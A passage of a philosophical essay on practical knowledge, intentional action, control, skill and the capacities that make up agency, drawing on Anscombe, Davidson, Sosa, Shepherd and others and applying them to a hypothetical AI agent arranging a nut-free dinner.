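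*Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (Shepherd and Carter, 2022) presents a case to which that reply does not apply. The baseball player Albert Pujols is trying for a base hit, which means hitting the ball so that the fielders can't stop him from reaching at least first base. In 2003 he succeeded in 35.9% of his official attempts, compared with 26.3% for the average major-league player. Suppose that he intends to get a hit, believes as he swings that he is getting one, swings with superb control, and gets it. It is hard to deny that he got the hit intentionally. Yet a player who fails almost two times in three doesn't seem to know, as he swings, that he is getting a hit.

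They explain this by arguing that knowledge tolerates less risk than intentional action does. Many philosophers think that knowledge must be "safe", meaning that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. Shepherd and Carter argue that Pujols lacks knowledge by other standards too. Ernest Sosa thinks knowledge requires a true belief that comes from a highly reliable ability to form such beliefs, and they suggest that this reliability must be closer to 90% than to a batting average. On another theory, a knower must be able to rule out the relevant alternatives, and a batter cannot rule out that a fielder will catch the ball.

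Similarly, Beth tries to crack eggs without letting any run down the side of the bowl, and she often fails. When she succeeds, it is partly because of her care and not just luck.

Juan Piñeros Glasscock had argued against the principle with a different case. Sisyphus is mopping a floor with water that gets steadily dirtier. At some moment he is still cleaning the floor but can't know that he is, because a moment later he will only be moving dirt around. Sisyphus's control is running out, whereas Pujols has just as much control when he gets the hit as when he doesn't.

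The Pujols case is a counterexample to the same-description principle, including Small's version, which also requires the agent to know that success will be no accident. It isn't a counterexample to a principle that requires only true belief, since Pujols correctly believes that he is getting a hit. If we accept Davidson's verdict, the carbon copier case counts against this weaker principle too.

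Carlotta Pavese tries to save a knowledge condition by requiring only that the agent know she is sufficiently likely to succeed by the means she is using. Shepherd and Carter answer with the example of Ticha, a good but pessimistic basketball player who puts her chance of scoring at about 25% when it is 50%. They argue that she can score intentionally even though her estimate is false and so cannot be knowledge.

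A defender might say instead that Pujols knows he is getting a hit whatever happens next. Kim Frost objects that any knowledge requires the mind to agree with the facts, and not by accident. John McDowell, in a passage Ozaltun quotes, also insists that what agents say they are doing must be "true in the ordinary way". So if Pujols strikes out, he did not know he was getting a hit.

None of these cases defeats the some-description principle. Pujols knows that he is swinging at a ball, and Beth knows that she is cracking an egg. Shepherd and Carter leave this principle open, though they suspect that deeply habitual behaviour and very fast reactions may pose problems for it. They also discuss Schwenkler's (2019) argument that exceptions to the stronger principle are too unusual to threaten the spirit of Anscombe's view. Beth's case suggests that such exceptions are common. They tend to occur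 towards the far end of Anscombe's series of means and ends, where success depends on the world. Even then, agents can usually say which step they are taking and what it is for.

### Where the knowledge comes from

David Velleman and Kieran Setiya hold that an intention is a kind of belief. That would explain why people usually know what they are intentionally doing, since someone who has the intention already has the belief, and having the belief helps make it true. Velleman adds that people want to know what they are doing, which gives them a motive to do what they expect to do.

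The carbon copier is a problem for this theory, since he seems to intend to make ten copies without believing that he is making them. Campbell raises a different problem. The coffee drinker may know both that she is drinking her coffee and that she is sloshing it over the side. If both are beliefs, something else has to explain why only one guides what she does. Velleman could reply that she is motivated to make only the first belief true. But then her motive explains much of the difference, which leaves less for the claim that an intention is a belief to explain.

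Campbell's own view is that practical knowledge involves an intention in place of a belief. Most philosophers think that all knowledge involves belief, so she needs a different general theory of knowledge, and she takes it from John Hyman. On Hyman's theory, knowledge is an ability to be guided by facts:

Someone knows that something is so if and only if that fact itself can be her reason for an action or for an attitude such as a belief, a wish or a doubt.

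An example shows how this differs from having a true belief for good reasons. Henry watches McEnroe win a Wimbledon final on television and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. The cameras have failed and the broadcast is a recording of last year's match, but McEnroe happens to be winning again. Henry infers that his brother, who backed McEnroe, has won £100. His reason is that he believes McEnroe is the champion. The fact that McEnroe is the champion can't be his reason, and that is why Henry doesn't know it.

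An ability usually rests on some state of its owner, as a bird's ability to fly rests partly on its anatomy. Campbell proposes that the ability to use ordinary facts as reasons rests on belief, while the ability to use the fact that one is intentionally doing something rests on intention. Her evidence is how people talk. A woman checking her wallet explains, "Because I am going to the bar." If someone then asks why, she says that she owes a friend a drink, which is a reason for going, not evidence that she is on her way. Suppose she then meets her housemate and absent-mindedly walks home with her. When the friend rings, she will say that she meant to go. It would be odd for her to say that all the evidence had pointed to her going. Campbell's proposal is that an intention remains when this kind of knowledge fails, rather than the mere belief that remains when ordinary knowledge fails.

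This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. The woman with the wrong cup might well say "I thought this was mine", which reports a belief. Campbell can allow that she has a false belief and still say that her mistaken performance, not the false belief, spoils her practical knowledge. An intention isn't sufficient for practical knowledge, either. The carbon copier intends to make ten copies, but he cannot take the fact that he is making ten as his reason for promising a copy to each of ten colleagues. So on the ability account, he doesn't know that he is making ten. This is the right result, though the account gives no general formula for what else he would need.

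In a third group of theories, skill supplies the missing element. Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese hold that people know what they are doing because they know how to do it, and their view doesn't depend on any particular account of knowing how. Small says that someone acting intentionally knows what she is doing, why, and how, and revises the "how" as she meets obstacles. Frost treats practical knowledge as a capacity that people sometimes exercise imperfectly. He uses this to explain an odd remark by Anscombe, who imagined writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut and said that her knowledge would have been the same even if the chalk had failed. Frost suggests that only her capacity would have been the same.

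Skill explains why a practised cook can say that she is making a stew, while a beginner can perhaps say only that he is trying to. But skill doesn't remove the problem that an action may fail. Shepherd and Carter point out that a batter can make no mistake and still be out, so not every failure is an imperfect exercise of a capacity.

### Three ways a machine could report what it is doing

Suppose someone interrupts the AI agent arranging the dinner and asks what it is doing. It replies, "I am booking a nut-free caterer for eight people." The reply is true, but the agent could have arrived at it in three ways.

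1. It reads its own log. The record shows a search for caterers, an email about nuts and a half-completed booking form, and the system infers what it must be doing.
2. It predicts its own output. It has information about how it usually behaves with requests like this one, and works out that its next steps will amount to booking a caterer.
3. It states the plan that is producing its behaviour. Some state of the system is selecting and ordering the steps, and the reply draws on that same state.

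*The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge* uses Anscombe's bell-ringer to set out the inference behind the first kind of report: somebody is ringing the bell, I am that person, so I am ringing the bell. The conclusion is true and about the speaker, but it isn't practical knowledge. A different program with access to the same log could give the same answer about the AI agent. Predicting one's own output resembles a person's forecast that she will lose her temper at a family lunch. If she stays calm, her forecast was wrong, but she hasn't failed at what she was doing.

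| Theory | Reading the log | Predicting its output | Stating the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anscombe | No | No | Yes, if the system's understanding of means and ends gives its behaviour its order |
| Velleman and Setiya | No | Only if the prediction helps to bring the behaviour about in the way an intention does | Yes, if the plan includes a belief about what the system is doing |
| Campbell | No | No | Yes, if the plan is an intention and the system can use the fact that it is carrying it out as a reason |
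| Skill theories | No | No | Yes, as far as the system knows how to carry out the plan |

Predicting and planning are unusually close in a language model. It produces text a piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If it writes "I will now email the caterer", that sentence makes it more likely to send the email. A forecast can therefore help cause what it describes. This comes close to Velleman's idea of an intention. Campbell's theory requires more, because an intention also sets a standard for the performance. If the email bounces, the system should look for another address and not just report that it has sent no email.

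An AI agent on a long task may have to consult its notes to find out how far it has got, which also complicates the question of whether it has practical knowledge. People do this too, and they still have practical knowledge. Anscombe said that any operation involves two kinds of knowledge: the account the agent could give without observing, and an account of what is happening to the material at that moment. An agent can get the second kind from a record of payments that shows whether the deposit has gone through.

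The same words in a file can also work like the shopper's list or like the detective's. If the AI agent wrote "eight guests, no nuts" at the start and uses the note to choose its next step, the note works like the shopper's list, even though the system has to read it. A transcript that the surrounding software records automatically is more like the detective's list. One could tell which role a note has by creating a mismatch, such as a note that lists eight guests and a booking for six. A system that corrects the booking is treating the note as a plan, and one that changes the note to "six" is treating it as a record.

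A plan that researchers can find inside a system may not be the one producing its behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a language model moving around a grid described in text, and reports a gap between the information that can be decoded from the model's internal states and what drives its choice of action. It is also unclear whether such states are intentions. On the AITEC podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses his work assessing language models for planning, commitment and a directive function. He finds that they resemble intenders in some respects but not in others.

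Zhang and Varshney's 2025 workshop paper, *Conceptualizing Agency*, applies Anscombe to AI, though it is mostly concerned with the people who use AI. A man has an AI tool draw part of a sketch. When someone asks why he shaded the arm that way, he can only say that the AI did it, so he has lost some practical knowledge of his own drawing. Human collaboration can have the same effect, but a sailor who doesn't know why he is hauling a rope can rely on the captain, who does. Zhang and Varshney deny that an AI system can take the captain's place, because they think it isn't conscious and its explanations only simulate giving reasons.

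The point about users is a good one, and it applies to anyone who has an AI agent arrange a dinner and can't say why it chose the caterer. The claim about the system needs more argument. None of the theories in the table lists consciousness as a separate condition, although some of Anscombe's followers describe practical knowledge as a form of self-consciousness. Zhang and Varshney would have to show either that a system can't state a plan in the required way without consciousness, or that stating a plan in that way doesn't amount to giving a reason.

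Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route, as part of an argument about moral responsibility. He argues that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs, learned from data, fully characterise how a language model works, and that its outputs are therefore neither commitments of its own nor guided by reasons. He is surely right that picking an output at random is not choosing it, but the rest of the argument needs more support. Anscombe's account allows one piece of behaviour to have many true descriptions. A complete description of the shopper's nerves and muscles would not mention butter or his reasons for wanting it, yet he would still be shopping for butter. Similarly, a mathematical description of a language model does not by itself rule out a further description in terms of means and ends.

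## Competence, skill and knowing how

People sometimes get what they wanted without doing anything to bring it about. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could be rid of both by loosening his hold. This thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go, and they also cause his hand to open, but he does not let go intentionally or even choose to.

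The example is awkward for Davidson's own theory, on which an intentional action is one caused by the beliefs and desires that rationalise it. Adding an intention doesn't help. Suppose the climber forms the intention to let go, and forming it frightens him so badly that his hand shakes loose before he acts on it. His intention has caused what he intended, but losing his grip is still something that happened to him, not something he did.

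The same could happen to a machine. Suppose an AI agent plans to cancel a caterer, but writing out the plan uses up its memory and crashes the program. The connection drops, so the caterer's website automatically releases the unpaid reservation. The plan caused the cancellation, but the AI agent did not cancel the reservation.

Philosophers call these deviant causal chains. In the climber's case, the deviation occurs between his state of mind and his movement, but it can also occur after the movement. Davidson borrows an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that the wanted effect must come about in roughly the way the agent expected in his practical reasoning. This condition excludes the pig case, since the man expected a bullet to kill the victim, but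 it doesn't exclude the climber's case, since he correctly reasoned that loosening his hold would free him of the weight.

Davidson once believed that the right kind of causation could be described without circularity, but he came to "despair of spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalise it. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* reports that Davidson regarded any attempt to specify the right causal history as hopeless and even harmful, and argues that this defeatism contains a valuable insight. Torbjörn Tännsjö's *On deviant causal chains* (2009) holds that no general criterion is needed. Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021) reports more drastic conclusions. Ezio Di Nucci takes deviant chains as a reason to abandon causal theories of action. John Hyman blames a theory of causation that leaves out powers and dispositions for the problem, and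 thinks it disappears once they are included.

### Accurate, adroit and apt

Ernest Sosa's answer also relies on a power, the agent's competence. His standard example is an archer, whose shot we can judge in three ways. It is accurate if it hits the target. It is adroit if it manifests the archer's skill, whether or not it hits. It is apt if it hits because of that skill.

An apt shot must be accurate and adroit, but a shot can be both without being apt. Suppose an archer shoots well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the bullseye. The shot was accurate and adroit, but it hit the target because of the second gust rather than the archer's skill.

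The climber's hand did what he wanted, so in Sosa's terms the result was accurate. But it manifested no competence at letting go of ropes, so it was neither adroit nor apt. If he had deliberately started to open his fingers and a cramp had thrown them open before he could finish, the case would be like the arrow in the wind, with a competent start and a successful end but the wrong connection between them.

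Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries. How reliable is enough depends on the task. A baseball player who gets a hit in a third of his attempts is excellent, but a cook who keeps nuts out of only a third of her nut-free dinners is dangerous.

A complete competence has three parts:

- The **seat** is the skill itself, which a good cook keeps even when she is asleep.
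- The **shape** is her present state, such as being awake, sober and free of fever.
- The **situation** is what the task needs from the surroundings, such as a working oven and enough light to see by.

If the power fails on Saturday afternoon and the stew stays raw, the cook lacks the right situation, and we learn nothing about her skill. The distinction between seat, shape and situation carries over fairly easily to an AI agent. The seat would include what the agent acquired in training. Its shape might include whether the guests' emails are still in the text it is working from, and its situation might include whether the caterer's booking page loads. A tester who reports only that the system failed to book a dinner hasn't said which of the three was missing, and each needs a quite different remedy.

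*Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* argues that competences can depend on context and still be intrinsic to their owner. The question arises because a complete competence may seem to belong partly to the agent's surroundings if it includes a situation. Rae Langton makes the similar point that a thing can have a causal power by itself, although we have to mention other things to say what the power is. For example, a key has its shape whatever is near it, but we can't explain what the key can do without mentioning a lock.

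### Knowledge as a kind of success

Sosa developed this scheme mainly for the theory of knowledge. Sosa (2008) treats a belief as a performance that succeeds on one level if it is true, on a second if it is competent, and on a third if it is true because competent. Basic knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge, is apt belief. In his example, Henry believes that McEnroe is this year's Wimbledon champion. The belief is true and sensibly formed, but Henry has been watching last year's match, so his belief is true by luck and is therefore neither apt nor knowledge.

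One difficulty is that it can also be right to form no belief. Someone who suspends judgement makes no attempt to reach the truth on the question, so it is puzzling that we should assess her by the same standards as someone who forms a belief. Sosa responds by adding a second level, at which the performer assesses the risks of trying. A good hunter chooses which shots to take as well as aiming them, and Sosa calls a performance fully apt if a competent assessment of this sort guides it to success. *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing* (2018) objects that judging is less like his practical examples than he supposes, and attributes the problem to his account of guessing. Even if that objection is right, the second level makes good sense for action. For example, an AI agent that can't find out whether a caterer uses nut oil does better to withhold the deposit than to pay it.

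Timothy Williamson also compares action with knowledge, but he doesn't explain either in terms of competence. Knowledge and action have opposite directions of fit, like the detective's list and the shopper's. On his view, intention stands to action as belief stands to knowledge. A belief that falls short of knowledge is defective even if it is true, and an intention that doesn't result in action is defective even if what was intended happens anyway. Henry's belief is defective in the first way, and the climber's intention in the second.

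Williamson argues that we can't analyse knowledge as belief plus further conditions. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified true belief may not be knowledge, and philosophers have been finding counterexamples to the proposed repairs ever since. Williamson thinks the causal theory of action has failed in a similar way. In a passage Shepherd quotes, he says people still try to rescue it "by adding epicycles, but none has worked". He recommends starting with action and understanding intention as the state that aims at it.

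If he is right, finding an intention-like state inside a machine, a matching result, and a causal link between them could not show that the machine acts. The crashed booking program supports this useful warning. But the failure of past analyses is only moderate evidence that no analysis can succeed, and even someone who takes action as basic needs some way to tell whether a new kind of system is acting. Sosa's scheme leaves a similar gap, because it relies on a success "manifesting" a competence without defining "manifesting" in simpler terms. We can see that the second gust keeps the archer's hit from manifesting competence, but for an unfamiliar system it would help to know what to look for.

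### Control as success that can be repeated

Shepherd suggests asking whether the agent could do it again. He imagines Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who has seen a film about believing in oneself. Frankie shuts his eyes, swings with the intention of hitting a home run, and hits one. If we changed the speed of the pitch by one mile an hour, raised the pitch by an inch, or made Frankie slightly more tired, he would nearly always miss. So he had very little control over whether he hit a home run, even though he intended to and did.

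An agent has control, on this account, if its behaviour repeatedly matches its plan, including when circumstances get in the way. Shepherd takes his notion of a plan from Myles Brand, who models one as

Φ = ⟨A, h, g⟩

where A is a set of types of action, h puts them in order according to which depends on which, and g says which results are goals. The goals have to be listed separately, because two people can follow the same recipe in the same order, one to have a cake and the other to test the recipe. If the cake comes out badly, the first has failed and the second has learned what she wanted to know.

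An agent's control with respect to a goal G is then its rate of success across a set of circumstances C:

control = (number of circumstances in C in which the agent achieves G) ÷ (number of circumstances in C)

In each of these circumstances, the agent must have a plan that includes G, and the plan must help cause the agent's behavior. We can also set a stricter or looser standard for success. In Shepherd's example, Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times. His control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on the standard, and all three figures are informative about his throwing.

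These figures mean little unless C is "well selected". C must be large enough that adding more cases would hardly change the result, and whoever selects it has to say what stays fixed, what varies and by how much. Some circumstances are irrelevant. Shepherd remarks that being unable to decide what to do after the death of the last black hole doesn't count against a decision-maker.

Suppose we are comparing two AI agents that book caterers. Agent A succeeds in 90% of familiar conditions, where the websites look like those it has used before, but in only 20% of altered conditions. Agent B succeeds in 75% of familiar conditions and 70% of altered ones. If w is the share of familiar conditions in the set, their overall rates are:

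A: 0.90w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.20 + 0.70w

B: 0.75w + 0.70(1 − w) = 0.70 + 0.05w

| Share of familiar conditions | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 34% | 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 72.5% |
| 77% | 74% | 74% |
| 90% | 83% | 74.5% |

The two agents have equal control when w, the share of familiar conditions, is 10/13, or about 77%. Agent A has more control above that share, and Agent B has more below it. The agents themselves are the same in every row. Someone who always orders from the same few caterers has reason to choose A, while someone moving to a new city has reason to choose B.

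What counts as "altered" matters as much as the weighting. Agent A's 20% might be the average of 38% with unfamiliar menus and 2% with an unfamiliar booking form. Its judgement about food would then be only mediocre, but it could hardly cope with a new form at all, and the 20% average doesn't show this difference. Shepherd resists combining all the sets into one basic level of control for the same reason. He compares an agent's control to a histogram with many dimensions, and doesn't expect a clear answer in every case about which agent has more control.

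The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman faced this problem with dispositions such as fragility. They imagine an object that no human could break but any giant could, and another that breaks under light pressure but survives everything giants can do, because giants can't press lightly. Humans would call only the second one fragile, and giants only the first. Manley and Wasserman let the weighting of circumstances depend on who is speaking. That seems right for control too, but it doesn't make control a matter of opinion, because how often an agent succeeds is a fact once someone has fixed the circumstances and the weights.

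### Back to the climber

Shepherd uses this account of control to say when a plan causes behaviour in the right way. We start with the circumstances the agent was actually in, including its mood and state of tiredness, and consider how they could easily have varied. The behaviour is non-deviantly caused if it meets three conditions:

1. It fits the plan about as well as the agent's behaviour normally does in circumstances like these.
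2. It came about by a causal route that leads to that degree of fit often enough.
3. The plan was among its causes.

The climber fails the second condition, at least if his nerves are like most people's. If he had been a little less tired or more frightened, his trembling might have made him clutch the rope harder. A climber who calmly opens his hand would have dropped the other man in nearly all of these cases.

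One might object that some people can't help succeeding. If the climber's grip were so weak that a deep breath or a glance downwards would make him lose the rope, his trembling would reliably lead to success too. Shepherd replies that this depends on the climber's plan, because if the climber planned to let go in a certain way, what happened may not fit that plan. But Shepherd accepts that success can be this easy. He imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin, with almost no control over its movements. It intends to fall, and any movement will make it fall. He says its fall is non-deviantly caused and there is nothing wrong with this.

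This is harder to accept in the climber's case. If his nerves open his hand every time he wants to drop somebody, and his plan is only "drop him", he meets all three conditions, but the fall still seems to be something that happens to him. I think one would naturally say that his hand isn't responding to the rest of what he wants, since it would open just the same if he had meant to wait until the other man was over a ledge. Repetition in similar circumstances is good evidence that an agent is in control, but only if the plan changes in some of those cases.

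Wayne Wu approaches the problem through psychology. An agent usually faces many things it could respond to and many ways of responding. Wu thinks it exercises control when its intention directs its attention to link one of those things to one of those responses. Shepherd objects that by requiring the link to be "appropriate", Wu assumes what needs explaining, since an intention could also direct attention deviantly. He also doubts that a mechanism found in humans sets the standard for every kind of agent. Shepherd's own conditions mention no particular mechanism, so they do not exclude machines.

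Shepherd allows that a system can have control in the engineer's sense, as a thermostat controls temperature, without being an agent. For an agent to exercise control, it must have a state that represents something as to be done and that moves the agent towards doing it, not by accident but partly because of what the state represents. The state must also belong to the agent as a whole and not just to one of its sub-systems. Shepherd relies on an intuitive grasp of this last requirement, which is reasonable for people, but it is much less clear how to apply it to an AI agent made up of a language model, a store of notes and several other programs.

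### Skill needs good plans as well

Someone can carry out every plan perfectly and still be bad at what he is doing. Shepherd's example is a basketball player called Fish, who makes exactly the moves he intends, but they are the wrong moves. His coaches prefer players with slightly less control and a better idea of how to win. So on Shepherd's account, someone is skilled at an activity if he succeeds often enough by the standards of that activity, and does so because of both his control and his ability to form good plans.

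He grades skill by how often the agent achieves a goal, how many of the activity's goals it achieves, and how wide a range of circumstances it can do this in. An agent may be excellent in one respect and poor in another, like a tennis player who wins only on clay. Agent A in the catering example is somewhat like this player, because it does well mainly in a narrow range of circumstances.

Jason Stanley and Williamson say that a very strong man might win a boxing match without being a skilled boxer, because strength is not part of skill. Shepherd disagrees, and adapts the example to a fictional boxer, El Oso, who is eight feet tall, has slow hands and poor aim, and has won all 57 of his fights by knockout. Shepherd says that El Oso is skilled, but that he did not have to work for most of his skill.

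The dispute is partly about the word "skill", but it affects how we describe computers. An AI agent may find a suitable caterer because it can read a thousand menus while a person reads two. Stanley and Williamson would presumably treat much of that advantage like El Oso's shoulders, as something that helps performance but isn't part of skill. Shepherd would count it towards skill, provided the agent still had to form a decent plan and control its execution. Shepherd's approach is more useful for predicting whether the dinner will arrive, but less useful for finding out how much the agent understands about dinners.

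### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what sort of knowledge skilled people have when they know how to do something. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means consulting truths about how to act and then following them. He argued that consulting a truth is itself something people can do intelligently or stupidly. A cook who considers the rule "brown the meat first" while making a fruit salad, for example, has picked the wrong rule. If picking the right one required consulting a second rule about picking rules, picking the second would require a third, and so on without end, so she could never start cooking. Ryle concluded that knowing how is a complex of abilities and dispositions rather than a kind of knowing that. These abilities and dispositions show in how people perform, notice their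 mistakes and learn from them.

Ryle's regress arises only if using knowledge always requires a separate act of consulting it. Stanley and Williamson denied this in *Knowing How* (2001), using an example from Carl Ginet. Someone who leaves a room by turning the doorknob uses her knowledge that turning it opens the door, without first saying this to herself. They seem to be right. Ryle's argument works against the view that people recite facts to themselves before every intelligent act, but it doesn't show that knowing how is different from knowing facts.

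Stanley and Williamson's positive case starts from grammar. Someone who knows where to buy lentils knows, of some place, that she can buy lentils there. "Knows how to" looks like the same construction, and so they propose:

S knows how to φ if and only if, for some way w of φ-ing, S knows that w is a way for S to φ.

A beginner can watch a cyclist, be told correctly that this is a way for him to ride a bicycle, and still fall off because he doesn't know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that, to know how, he must think of the way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics suspect that thinking of a way practically is just being able to follow it, in which case the theory still relies on ability to explain knowing how.

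Ability theorists also have to explain why a pianist who has lost her arms still seems to know how to play, although she can't. They could use Sosa's distinctions to reply that she keeps at least part of the seat of her competence but has lost the bodily condition for using it.

Carlotta Pavese has done most to explain what the practical element might be. She thinks that knowing how to make ravioli is knowing a practical answer to the question "How could I make ravioli?", and she compares practical answers to computer programs. One program can be simpler, faster or more reliable than another that does the same job, and one cook's answer can likewise be better than another's. This lets Pavese explain why knowing how comes in degrees, which is hard to explain if knowing a fact is all or nothing.

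Shepherd doesn't object to this account of knowing how, but he denies that skill is the same thing as knowing how. Pavese sets aside strength, fitness and the precision of movement that comes with practice, on the grounds that they don't affect what a person knows. Shepherd answers that they clearly affect how skilled the person is. Two cooks might know exactly the same things about filleting fish, yet one might have a much steadier hand.

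In later work (2017), Stanley and Williamson describe skill as a disposition to acquire knowledge that is fit to guide action. This explains how skilled people cope with surprises. A good cook, for example, notices that the onions are about to burn and turns the heat down. But the account makes the cooking itself an inessential result of her skill, and Brian Weatherson finds it suspicious to separate physical skill so sharply from the physical.

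Shepherd goes further and argues that skill doesn't require knowledge at all. He imagines an animal that has never met a rival and finds one raiding its burrow. The animal senses a threat and is very good at defending burrows, although it has no beliefs about how to do it. He also imagines someone who sees drops as shorter than they are and who might become better at parkour because she is less afraid to jump.

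The second case shows that a mistake can help, but the jumper presumably knows a lot else about ledges. The burrow case is a stronger test. A defender of Stanley and Williamson would have to say either that the animal knows something it can't put into concepts, or that it isn't skilled. Shepherd admits that he may be wrong about such cases, and he thinks most complicated human skills do involve knowledge.

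He has a better argument about what knowledge contributes. Suppose the climber's hand trembles because of his true belief that letting go is how to kill the other man, rather than because of his intention. Knowledge, like intention, can then cause behaviour deviantly. So an agent must be able to use the right knowledge as well as have it.

### A method that nobody can state

A system might learn from thousands of past bookings to pick reliable caterers, even though neither it nor its developers can explain how it does so. This inability alone does not count against the system on any of these theories. Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright, and Stanley and Williamson allow that a person can know that *this* is the way to do something without being able to describe it further.

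Ryle would look at how the system performs over time. He pointed out that we don't call a clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a well-drilled seal intelligent for doing its tricks perfectly. A system that only repeats what its training rewarded is like the seal. If the system notices that its usual caterers have started arriving late, works out why, and chooses differently, Ryle would have much less reason to deny that it knows how to choose a caterer.

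According to Stanley and Williamson, and to Pavese, the system must know that its way of choosing is a way for it to succeed. On the usual view of knowledge, it therefore needs beliefs. Pavese's comparison with programs makes it easier to imagine what a machine's practical answer could be, because training produces something that functions as a program although nobody wrote it. But a system can have a program that works without knowing that it works. Finding the right information stored in the system would not be enough either, because the system might not use that information when it chooses, as with the language model that moved around a grid.

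Shepherd's account is the least demanding. He finds it plausible that an agent trained on a set of stimuli and responses is skilled if it does well at some simple activity, even with no notion of what its training was for. But he requires the agent to have plans. If our system turns requests into names of caterers without representing anything as something to be done, it is reliable but does not exercise control as an agent does.

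Goldwasser (2024), in *A Powers Framework for Mental Action*, holds that skilled mental action, such as calculating or imagining, is intelligent because the agent has shaped its own capacities through training and practice. This requirement would seem to rule out most AI systems, since their developers usually do the shaping. But it is hard to apply even to people, because parents and teachers shape many of a child's skills before the child has any say. It is also odd to suppose that if two cooks now perform alike, and correct the same mistakes for the same reasons, only the one who chose to practise is cooking intelligently.

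Language models also raise the opposite problem, because they can often state a method they don't follow. An AI agent might recite every precaution for a guest with a nut allergy and then book a caterer whose dessert is an almond tart. Reciting the precautions is some evidence that it has the facts, but nobody in this dispute thinks it amounts to skill. A better test of skill would be to list the dessert as "frangipane", which is made with almonds, and see whether the agent asks for a different dessert.

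## The full set of practical powers

An AI agent might compare menus very well but never notice that a guest has cancelled. To describe what such a system has and lacks, we need a list of the powers that make up practical agency. We also need to know whether a system can have one without the rest. Researchers have proposed several lists, most of them with machines in mind.

### Four proposals

A computer scientist and a philosopher, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities in a working paper that they updated in July 2026:

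1. **Representation:** detecting and representing one's surroundings, one's own state and the things one could do.
2. **Goal-directedness:** having or acquiring goals, and using one's resources to pursue them.
3. **Expectation:** assigning an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. **Decision-making:** selecting and starting a behaviour, for example because it has the highest expected value.
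5. **Planning and self-monitoring:** forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. **Learning:** noticing when things turn out differently from what one expected, and revising one's expectations.
7. **Autonomy:** doing all this more or less without outside control.

Each capacity comes in degrees, so an agent has a profile rather than a single score. A sponge larva can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and turn itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton count both as agents that have these capacities to a low degree, but they don't count a grain of sand that a current carries along a path similar to the larva's. More sophisticated agents can also remember particular events, reason logically, reflect on themselves and regulate their conduct by norms.

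In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes five dimensions of agency. A system has the lowest level of goal-directedness if describing it as pursuing certain states helps to predict or explain its behaviour. Autonomy is the ability to start behaving without a prompt and, at a higher level, to rely more on learning than on what a designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, which Dung thinks a system has if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

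A higher level of goal-directedness requires a system to work out what each action would lead to and how much that outcome is worth. A system that acts from habit has only learned which actions have been rewarded in which situations. Experimenters can distinguish the two in animals by making a reward undesirable. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the same food later makes it ill. A rat that represents the outcome will press less, while a rat acting from habit will keep pressing for a while.

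By contrast, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a threshold for agency. An agent's actions must always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on how it can interact with its surroundings, and on the surroundings themselves. Its actions must change these in turn. It must also develop new goals while pursuing those it was born with or designed to have. A capuchin monkey that has learned from its peers to crack food open with a stone, for example, may go on to try the method on objects it has never seen another monkey open. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language models of the time were not yet agents, because developers still prescribed what they should learn and how.

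*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which makes eight types. An adult who signs a contract has individual, legal, human agency, and a corporation has collective, legal, non-human agency. Fourie calls three of the types conventional, three contested and two controversial. The controversial types are individual, non-human legal agency and individual, non-human moral agency, which a single AI system would need.

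| Proposal | What it lists | Result for a given system | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chai and Railton | Representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, autonomy | A profile on seven scales | Weighing final ends against each other, giving one up |
| Dung | Goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, intentionality | A profile on five scales | Weighing final ends against each other, carrying out plans reliably |
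| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Conduct shaped by individual history, repertoire and environment, and the forming of new goals | Agent or not an agent | Reasoning about means, giving up a goal |
| Fourie | Moral or legal, individual or collective, human or non-human | One of eight types | All practical powers |

Fourie's typology might help a court decide who is liable for a bad booking, but it wouldn't help anyone choose an AI agent to make the booking. The other proposals do list powers, but they include little about final ends, the things an agent pursues for their own sake. Suppose the cook gives up her monthly dinners to see more of her children. She has weighed two ends against each other and dropped one. In Chai and Railton's account, an agent can assign values to its possible actions only once it has goals or some measure of value. They note that people mostly set the end goals of present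 AI systems and that natural agents also change their own end goals, but their seven capacities don't include the power to make such changes.

Dung's account covers part of this, because its high autonomy includes developing new goals and its intentionality includes rejecting one's reasons. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require new goals, but a new goal isn't necessarily a new final end. The capuchin's interest in cracking things open, for example, may still serve its old interest in food.

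Adopting a goal from someone else is not in itself a defect. The cook may be giving Saturday's dinner because a friend asked her to, but she could have refused, and she can still cancel it if her child falls ill.

### Pursuing ends that take time

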